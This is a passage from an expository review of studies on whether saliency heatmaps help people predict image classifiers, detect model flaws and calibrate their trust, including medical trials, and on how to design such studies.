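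The result may not hold for other pairs of networks. VGG-16 and AlexNet are weak by later standards, and *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* found that the more accurate of its 84 networks tended to have less human-like heatmaps. If people prefer human-like heatmaps, they may choose the less accurate of two strong networks.

A study of language models shows how much the choice of which two models to compare can matter. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) had 48 crowd workers compare models that answer questions about short passages. The workers saw the words each model had supposedly relied on and chose the model they thought would do better in real use. One pair was easy to judge because the worse model always answered with the first occurrence of the question's last word. In the other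 pair, the worse model was an ordinary one that scored about 20 points lower than the better one.

| Method used to highlight words | Better model chosen, easy pair | Better model chosen, harder pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 89% | 85% |
| Integrated Gradients | 95% | 52% |

A study with only the easy pair would have found both methods good. On the harder pair, people shown Integrated Gradients were just guessing, and in half of their comments they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. The 85% for the plain gradient is encouraging, but the highlighted words may have included the model's answer, which people could check against the passage. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided that problem by using pictures on which both networks gave the same answer.

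When people can see a model's mistakes, the mistakes seem to influence them more than the heatmaps do. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
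|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained to rely on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table gives median ratings. With two of the three methods, testers rated the model that relied on the background two points lower than the normal one, and most noted that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. Some recommended it anyway. The testers rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mostly because of its predictions. Predictions may have affected the other ratings too, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the heatmaps because it had no group that saw only predictions.

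### Learning to predict a classifier

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new picture. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* based a test on this idea. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Some participants also saw a heatmap with each of the five pictures, while others saw no heatmaps.

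Participants saw no heatmaps for the new pictures, because a heatmap can reveal the answer. A method that put a dot on the left for "wolf" and on the right for "husky" would let people predict perfectly without learning how the classifier works. Participants could look back at the five examples, so the test did not depend much on memory. One group saw a control heatmap that marked whatever stands out in a picture, without using the classifier.

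The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of 723, about 30 per group for each of three tasks. To be included, people had to pass a practice session in using heatmaps, a quiz on the instructions and three attention checks. The results therefore apply to people who had shown they could use heatmaps, so typical users might benefit less.

The utility score compares a group that saw heatmaps with the group that saw only predictions. For each session it is

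$$U = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after learning with heatmaps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after learning without heatmaps})}$$

and the overall score summarises the three sessions. A score of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. In the first task, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, like the one in the original wolf experiment. It was wrong on half of the pictures shown, so anyone who ignored the classifier and just named the animal would be right only half the time. With Grad-CAM, the scores for the three sessions were

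$$\frac{77.6}{55.7} = 1.39, \qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2} = 1.29, \qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9} = 1.34$$

which average 1.34. In other words, people who had learned with Grad-CAM predicted about 5.8 of every seven outputs correctly, compared with 4.3 for people who had learned without heatmaps.

In the second task, a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, the network ResNet-50 classified photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, and again half of the predictions shown were wrong.

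| Heatmap shown with the examples | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

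Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. The control heatmap didn't help in any task, so the benefits came from information about the classifier and not just from having an extra image. These benefits are much better evidence for heatmaps than high ratings are.

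The utility score understates how much the heatmaps helped with the leaves, though. People who learned without heatmaps already predicted about 75% of the leaf outputs correctly, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33. The share of mistakes the heatmaps prevented is a fairer comparison, and it was large in both cases. Grad-CAM reduced people's mistakes by 54% with the wolves, and the plain gradient reduced them by 39% with the leaves.

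The utility score measures whether people understand what a model does, which they need to know before they can judge where it will fail. A high score does not mean that the classifier is good. People learned to predict the wolf classifier's answers very well because its rule was simple, but they would still have to recognise that the background is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf.

### When seeing the place is enough

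With the wolves, the location of the heat shows the viewer what the classifier is using. Heat on the ground around the animal means snow or grass, and the viewer can apply that rule to the next picture. With the foxes, both kinds have ears, and heat on the ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or fur colour matters, so the viewer has no rule to apply.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested this explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted patches from the two classes looked. In general, the more alike they looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the paper suggests that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the patches that Integrated Gradients highlighted on the leaves had a similarity of 0.411, higher than that of any method on the foxes (0.378 to 0.410), and those heatmaps still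 helped. The mistakes of a strong network like ResNet-50 may also have many different causes, too many for anyone to learn from fifteen examples.

Other information can sometimes supply what a heatmap leaves out. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search. It did well on other photographs from the search but was only 82% accurate on a test set with a better balance of men and women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which alone could have many explanations, but the network was also labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Together, the heatmaps and the errors suggested that the network was relying on gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

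*Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis by one of the researchers behind the prediction test, concludes that heatmaps are enough to find biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. It proposes showing people both which visual concepts a network uses and where they are.

The best method also depended on the size of the feature. Grad-CAM worked well for a background that fills much of the picture, while the plain gradient showed it as scattered dots. On the leaves, where the classifier seemed to use the veins or the edge, the plain gradient was one of the best methods, and Grad-CAM was too coarse to show them clearly. A buyer who doesn't know which features a model uses therefore can't know in advance which method will help.

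Tests of faithfulness did not identify the useful methods either. In the prediction study, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful on a deletion test. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better. The study compared only six methods in each task, too few to confirm the paper's suggestion that faithfulness might make heatmaps less useful. A more likely explanation is that some faithful heatmaps are too hard to read. Step 2 of the argument could then be true of a heatmap from which people learn nothing about the model.

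### Foreseeing mistakes on new pictures

Unlike the wolf classifier, most networks don't follow one simple rule. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* studied an ordinary network, VGG-16, and asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the network would report a cat or a horse in 14 new pictures. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results, including some mistakes. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

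People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one picture out of 14. Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by always predicting that the network would report the animal, though participants did not know that this strategy would do better. They had a reason to try, since they earned £0.50 for each correct answer.

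One detail is more favourable to heatmaps. The paper reports all participants' accuracy on each kind of result, then gives accuracy on the network's mistakes again in its conclusion. The figures in the conclusion fit the 32 people who saw heatmaps, so we can calculate the figures for the other 32.

| What the network did | Predicted correctly without heatmaps | Predicted correctly with heatmaps |
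|---|---|---|
| Found an animal that was there | 79% | 80% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 30% | 44% |
| Reported an animal that was not there | 45% | 49% |

Nearly all of the gain came on pictures the network got wrong. Heatmaps seem to have made people slightly less likely to assume the network would be right, but they still failed to predict more than half of its mistakes. According to the paper, the study's design can't support firm conclusions about each kind of result separately, partly because the order of the pictures was not fully balanced.

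Heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. Participants listed features they thought it was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 84% of these were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without. People who saw no heatmaps more often mentioned the background and colour. The paper warns that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can cause mistakes but have no single location. People's confidence in their predictions was about the same with and without heatmaps.

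Nobody appears to have repeated either prediction experiment with a current vision transformer or vision-language model. The closest recent test is the distinction task in a 2026 pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues. People chose among four explanations of the same bird picture. With Grad-CAM, their choice matched the model's prediction 38.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With IsoPartFormer, which scores each part of the bird separately, it matched 51.5% of the time. The explanations came from different classifiers, and participants could see them while choosing, so these figures don't show whether anyone had learned to predict a model's decision on a new picture.

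## Whether heatmaps bring trust to the right level

Someone who can't predict a classifier's answers may still trust it the right amount. For example, a doctor may not know how a classifier classifies X-rays, but may know that it is right nine times in ten and does badly on blurred pictures. If she accepts its advice on clear pictures and double-checks it on blurred ones, her trust is calibrated. Heatmaps would be useful if they brought people closer to calibrated trust.

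### Reported trust and reliance

Most studies of explanations measure reported trust, which is what people say about a model. One example is the study in which 65 graduate students rated their trust in classifications of clothing and photographs. Reliance is how people use the model's answers, so researchers can observe it only if participants have a decision to make.

People's reported willingness to rely on an AI system only moderately predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the system's recommendations, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in that behaviour unexplained. Its correlation with how often they used the system's explanations was weaker, at 0.26.

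*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a similar gap among 19 intensive-care doctors who made prescribing decisions in a hospital's simulation suite. They looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't look longer at the explanations for the unsafe ones. How useful they said the explanations were didn't correlate with how much they looked at them. Gaze doesn't show what a doctor is thinking, but a doctor's praise for an explanation is poor evidence that it helped if the doctor barely looked at it.

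In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether easier measurements could replace observing people's decisions. In a proxy task, participants predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In the real task, they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people decided either, even when the ratings came from the same people doing the real task. A heatmap that helps people predict a wolf classifier's answers may therefore not improve their own decisions. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with heatmaps from current image models.

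### Counting changes of mind

Reliance is appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review from April 2026, found 22 studies that measured this through people's decisions. Ten of them only counted how often people's final answers matched right advice and differed from wrong advice. The drawback is that a doctor who ignored the AI and diagnosed pneumonia on her own still gets credit for relying on it if it also suggested pneumonia.

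Another ten studies used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people correct a wrong first answer when the advice is right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

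Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. In the following invented example, people classify 100 pictures with an AI that is right on 80 of them.

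| First answer and advice | Pictures | Right final answers, advice only | Right final answers, advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, right advice | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Right answer, wrong advice | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All pictures | 100 | 77 | 77 |
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 5 | | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The heatmap raises trust by 0.7 points and RAIR from 50% to 65%, but it lowers RSR from 70% to 40%, and people get the same number of pictures right as before. They agree with the AI more readily but are no better at telling when to agree. A study that reported only trust and RAIR would make the heatmap look like a success. With or without the heatmap, people would have gotten more pictures right by accepting every answer the AI gave.

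Real explanations can have this effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered, the kind of information a heatmap gives. The people who saw examples also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, but the plausible range for each ran from about 0% or 1% to more than 20%.

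Overall appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at spotting errors, because following advice more often improves the score whenever most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations also had no measurably different effect on how often people followed right advice than on how often they followed wrong advice.

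*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 306 people who decided on loan applications with an AI's help. Participants who could ask for explanations in a conversation trusted the AI more than those who used a dashboard. Both groups relied on it too much, and using a large language model for the conversation made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people the illusion of understanding the system in depth. Loan applications are tables of numbers, so the study doesn't show that heatmaps create the same illusion.

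### What pooled studies show about trust and decisions

Explanations seem to be only weakly linked to higher reported trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results for 2017 to 2024. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust.

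Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095, so the true correlation in a new study of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. In some settings, explanations may make almost no difference to trust.

The quality of the evidence is hard to judge because Atf and Lewis did not rate the studies' risk of bias. They did look for signs that journals had favoured positive results and found few. The 90 studies cover topics as different as data governance and interface design. Thirty of them measured trust through interviews or observation, so it is unclear what their correlations mean. Atf and Lewis also report their main result inconsistently. They give the pooled correlation as both 0.196 and 0.194, with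 test statistics of 17.1 and 7.7 respectively, and call the relationship both "moderate" and "weak". The first test statistic fits the reported interval, and "weak" is the better description.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether the trust was deserved. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a different meta-analysis, which found that people with an AI's advice decided about equally well with and without explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports seven positive results, five negative and six without a clear effect for attempts to improve reliance. It lists feature-based explanations among the methods that had no effect, and cognitive forcing among those that helped. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first.

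Twenty of the 22 studies in that review used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Results from people with little knowledge of the task and nothing at stake may not apply to radiologists.

### Skin lesions, heatmaps and 418 people

In May 2026, Ventura and colleagues published a study that measured calibration itself. They recruited 418 people in the UK, a sample meant to represent the population by sex, age and region, and showed each of them 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with the AI's score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A second score showed how familiar the picture was to the model, to indicate how far to rely on the prediction. Participants also saw a heatmap, made with Integrated Gradients and then smoothed.

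Participants first received one of five introductions. One contained no example predictions. Another showed two confident predictions, a third showed two unconfident ones, and a fourth showed one of each. In the fifth, participants also saw one of each, and were told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction and the heatmap, even though the lesion was the same.

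For each picture, participants used three sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The tenth of participants who estimated accuracy best earned an extra £1.50, a bonus that rewarded careful judgment without favoring high or low trust.

The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 between trustworthiness and accuracy, and 0.87 between trust and accuracy. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not separate the concepts without guidance. A more favourable reading is that people trusted each prediction about as much as they believed it to be accurate, which would be sensible. Either way, asking people whether a prediction is trustworthy only measures their trust again and gives no independent information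 about the model.

The researchers measured calibration by how far the ratings were from benchmarks such as the share of correct predictions among the 15 cases. Each of the five sets of cases included at least one confident mistake. The set a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the benchmarks, while the introductions accounted for only about 3% more. The most consistent effect of the introductions was a difference between people who had learned about the model's limitations and people who had seen no examples, but it appeared in only three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy.

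Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experienced mattered more than what they learned beforehand in the introductions. But the model's accuracy, the benchmark for judging their trust, also differed between sets of cases, and this alone can make the cases look important. Suppose everyone gives every prediction a trust rating of 70. If the model is right on 11 of 15 pictures (73%), the ratings are 3 points off. If it is right on 8 of 15 (53%), they are 17 points off. The set of cases then accounts for all the variation in calibration, even though it didn't change anyone's trust. The trust ratings themselves don't depend on the benchmark, and the sets accounted for only slightly more of their variation (6.4%) than the introductions did (5.4%).

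Calibration did not improve as people gained experience, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. Someone who can't recognise melanoma and gets no feedback can learn little from 15 predictions. The analysis over time was also limited, because the statistical models for tracking calibration from case to case did not give reliable results. The researchers could track only the level of trust, which fell slightly, and this decline was no longer significant once they accounted for the introductions.

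In all five groups, people's average trust was close to the share of correct predictions they had seen. This is encouraging, though Ventura and colleagues warn that it may be a coincidence. A good average also isn't enough for calibrated trust. If a model is right 70% of the time, a person can match that average by rating every prediction 70 without knowing which predictions to reject.

Participants given heatmaps, two scores and an introduction did not become better calibrated over 15 cases without feedback. Because every participant saw heatmaps, the study can't show whether the heatmaps made calibration better or worse.

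### A model that mistakes old age for pneumonia

Doctors know far more about X-rays than lay people know about skin lesions, so heatmaps might help them notice when a model uses the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

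Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers trained one of the biased models to predict a patient's age. They then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so it gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of the disease. Anyone able to interpret its heatmaps could have seen a warning in them, because they marked signs of age such as low bone density, and in one published example the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs.

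| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions only | Change in accuracy, predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points (−2.7 to 7.2). They may have reduced the harm by more than half, by a little or not at all, but the interval rules out that they removed it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not reduce the harm, which is more than this result can show. Still, it would be a mistake for a hospital to count on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model.

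The figures also partly favour heatmaps, because accuracy was slightly higher with them for both models. If we take the averages at face value, a model that is biased for some patients and sound for the rest would do more harm than good once the biased share exceeded about 20% without heatmaps, or 33% with them. These thresholds are rough, because neither gain in accuracy was large enough to be certain.

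The clinicians had a harder task than the students who noticed the snow in the wolf pictures, because the clinicians saw only three biased predictions and were trying to diagnose a patient. A viewer has to see that the ribs are bright on the heatmap, and also realise that ribs have little to do with pneumonia and that the prediction is therefore suspect. No one seems to have repeated this experiment with a current model.

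### Doctors who reject good advice

Clinicians can trust an AI too little as well as too much. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis. Participants failed to use good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and seeing the AI's opinion after giving their own answer raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. If clinicians reject too much good advice, an explanation that makes them more trusting can improve their decisions.

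The best evidence for this comes from a trial reported in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). In the trial, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding in the same 50 head CT scans on three separate occasions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Each reader worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between readers could not distort the comparison.

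The annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their accuracy and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Novices in particular rated the annotated advice as more useful, but the annotations did not save time.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the figures from the trial, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. Compared with working alone, having correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who would be right 75% of the time alone would be right about 85% of the time with this help. The 1.84 figure combines the benefits of the advice and the annotations, so it overstates what the annotations added. It also leaves out the scans on which the advice was wrong.

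The advice was right on 80% of the scans, which partly explains why rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. Encouraging readers to trust the AI more is a good policy only while the AI is accurate. For example, if readers reject a fifth of the correct advice and accept half of the wrong advice, then over 50 scans they make 8 mistakes by rejecting correct advice and 5 by accepting wrong advice. If the AI were right only half the time, the same readers would make 5 mistakes by rejecting correct advice and about 12 by accepting wrong advice.

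Other trials found smaller benefits or did not test wrong AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Adding the heatmap gave about one more correct reading per 125 scans, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies, 15.7% of those covered, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

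*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the advice participants received was correct. They could therefore improve only by agreeing with it more often, and RSR can't be calculated without some wrong advice.

These results agree with the accuracy gain that Senoner and colleagues found among radiologists. When the AI is mostly reliable, marks on a scan seem to help clinicians at least a little, and sometimes a lot.

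Clinicians also tend to say they like explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a 2024 review, found higher reported trust with explanations in four of seven imaging studies, little or no effect in two, and no clear result in one. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists who tried simulated tools for judging how far a cancer had spread said they were more likely to adopt the ones that gave explanations. This preference matters because a good tool helps only if doctors use it. But the same preference would also make doctors more likely to adopt a biased tool with attractive heatmaps.

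### Noticing that the advice has got worse

Calibrated trust has to fall when a model becomes less reliable, as can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a trial in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well 48 physicians adjusted. An AI helped them classify heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% did so when asked.

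In the last stage, the AI's answer was always wrong, but more than half of these physicians' answers were correct, so they were not simply following it. Still, the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong, and most of them did not report the change.

One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists this technique, called cognitive forcing, as helpful, but it did not improve performance here. In the last stage, the group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Heatmap users might do better or worse, because the trial concerned sounds, many participants were still in training, and real models rarely fail so completely.

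Explaining a model's uncertainty may be more useful than showing people a heatmap. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged an AI's classifications of blood cells. When they saw only an uncertainty score, they agreed with the AI's wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. When they also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, their confidence rose for right predictions and fell for wrong ones in two of the three kinds of case. Calibration requires this change, but five people are too few to show that it would happen again.

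DHInsights, a trade publication, reports a similar result for explanations written by a large language model. Physicians who read them were not significantly more accurate than physicians who saw only the AI's prediction, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. This can help patients even when the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who is wrong but unsure may order another test or ask a colleague. Heatmaps might have the same benefit, but trials that record only the diagnosis would miss it.

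## Designing a study that can support a claim about trust

A crowd worker's rating, a radiologist's accuracy and a doctor's confidence support different claims about heatmaps. The table lists the measurement needed for each claim that researchers might want to make.

| Claim | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|
| People like the heatmap | Ratings, or choices between heatmaps from unnamed methods |
| It matches human attention | Overlap with regions that people marked before seeing any heatmap, compared with the overlap of a control such as a bright centre |
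| It reflects the model | The change in the model's output when researchers alter the highlighted regions, compared with the change for other regions of the same size and shape |
| It exposes a flaw | How often people reject a model with a known flaw and accept a sound one, with and without the heatmap |
| It helps people catch errors | The shares of right and wrong predictions that people accept, with and without the heatmap |
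| It calibrates trust | Whether people rely on the model more where it is more reliable, and less after it gets worse, with and without the heatmap |

Ratings alone can show only that people like the heatmap. Claims about flaws, errors and calibration concern what people do with a model, so testing them requires an experiment in which people make decisions and the researchers know the right answers.

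### Models whose flaws the researchers know

Researchers can't tell real flaws from false alarms when they ask participants what is wrong with an ordinary model. They can solve this by planting a shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags, but they still have to check that the model uses it.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten versions of a skin-cancer classifier. The share of melanoma training pictures with an artificial microscope lens pasted on ranged from 0% to 90%, and the classifier relied more on the lens as that share rose. A series like this would let researchers test whether people's doubts about a model grow with its reliance on a shortcut such as the lens. Such a trend would be stronger evidence than a difference between one good model and one bad one.

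The check itself can give a false result. A common method, the linear probe, tests whether a simple formula can detect a feature from the values inside the network. Rane and colleagues applied it to the version trained on pictures without a lens. As they paired the lens more closely with melanoma in the test pictures, the lens's measured importance rose to as much as 12% of the total, although this network could not have learned the shortcut. It is safer to add the feature to pictures and see whether the predictions change.

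The supposedly sound model needs the same check, because a network can be sensitive to a feature that nobody planted. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), networks with ImageNet weights reacted more strongly to coloured patches beside a skin lesion than did networks trained on skin pictures without patches.

### A fixed share of wrong predictions

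Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and each participant judges 20 of its predictions, chosen at random. The average participant sees one mistake, and 36% of participants see none. Someone who accepts everything is right 95% of the time, so the experiment can barely distinguish careful participants from careless ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the share of mistakes in advance. For each collection of pictures, Nguyen and colleagues chose 50 right and 50 wrong predictions at each of three levels of difficulty, and added altered pictures.

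Researchers who fix the share of wrong predictions should tell participants in advance what it is. Otherwise, people who expect a good model will accept too many predictions when half of them are wrong, and the researchers may blame the heatmap. They can later weight the results to match the natural mix of pictures, but people may be less alert when mistakes are rare, and weighting can't reproduce that.

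### Comparison groups

A study of heatmaps needs at least four groups, all of which see the picture and the model's prediction. The first group sees only these, and the second also sees the model's confidence. The third sees the confidence and the real heatmap, and the fourth sees the confidence and a control heatmap.

The group that sees only predictions shows whether people would have done just as well without the heatmap. The confidence group is necessary because a confidence score takes less computation than a heatmap and may be just as useful. Comparing the real heatmap with the control heatmap shows how much of any benefit comes from information about the model.

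*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random highlights for comparison, researchers would have credited LIME with all 10 points.

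A study with a control heatmap still needs a group that sees no heatmaps, because a bad heatmap may make people perform worse. *Sparks of Explainability* reports an experiment in which uninformative heatmaps made people slightly worse at predicting a classifier's answers. On the experiment's fox pictures, people did better with plain gradient heatmaps than with the control, but equally well with no heatmap, so a comparison with the control alone would have made the gradient seem helpful.

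The control should also look like the real heatmap. If it looks crude, people may distrust it for its appearance and rate the real one higher for that reason alone. One way to make a similar-looking control is to apply the same heatmap method to a different network.

### What participants know and do

Participants shouldn't know which flaw to look for. If the instructions mention hospital tags, the study tests whether people can confirm a suspicion, while a buyer usually has to find the flaw first. Questions can also reveal the flaw, so any question about tags should come last. Researchers can measure how much a suspicion helps by giving a separate group a general warning, as in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

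Researchers should record decisions before they ask for opinions. Someone who has just said they trust a model may follow its next prediction to stay consistent. Most researchers who measure reliance also ask for a first answer before showing the AI's advice, so they can count changes of mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts 20 such studies among the 22 it covers. But answering first makes people think harder than they might at work, so another group should see the advice immediately.

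The right participants depend on the claim. Lay people can show whether a heatmap is readable, but most of them can't recognise melanoma, so their failure to catch a wrong diagnosis is weak evidence about whether dermatologists would catch it. In online studies, researchers also have to check that a person is answering. Ventura and colleagues used a test for bots and a trap question meant to catch participants who had an AI answer for them.

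Payment matters because participants with nothing at stake may rush, which would make a useful heatmap appear useless. The payment rule also determines what counts as a good decision. If a study pays the same for every correct diagnosis, a participant who thinks there is a 30% chance of melanoma should answer "benign". Suppose the researchers later count a missed melanoma as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The best answer is then "melanoma" whenever its probability is above 10%, so they will wrongly call the participant biased for giving the answer that was most likely to be paid.

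Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should use one scoring rule both to pay participants and to judge them, and should explain it beforehand. They say a study should also give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision, including how common each outcome is. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only 10 of those 39 had given any group of participants enough information to justify this.

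They also distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain decided well, even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a doctor who follows a model that is right 95% of the time may be acting sensibly even when it is wrong, so accepting a wrong answer is not necessarily overreliance.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study with five heatmap methods and four outcomes allows 20 comparisons. If no method has any effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers who report only that comparison will seem to have found a useful heatmap. They can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main comparison, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people before they collect data.

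Plans can change for good reasons, so researchers should also report what they changed. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), a study in which participants worked with a sham AI, includes a table of such changes. The researchers planned to test 46 people who had heard a negative description of the AI and then 46 who had heard a positive one. They ran short of time, so they moved on after 30 people in the negative group and finished with 66 in total. Because they reported this change, readers can take the smaller sample into account when judging the study.

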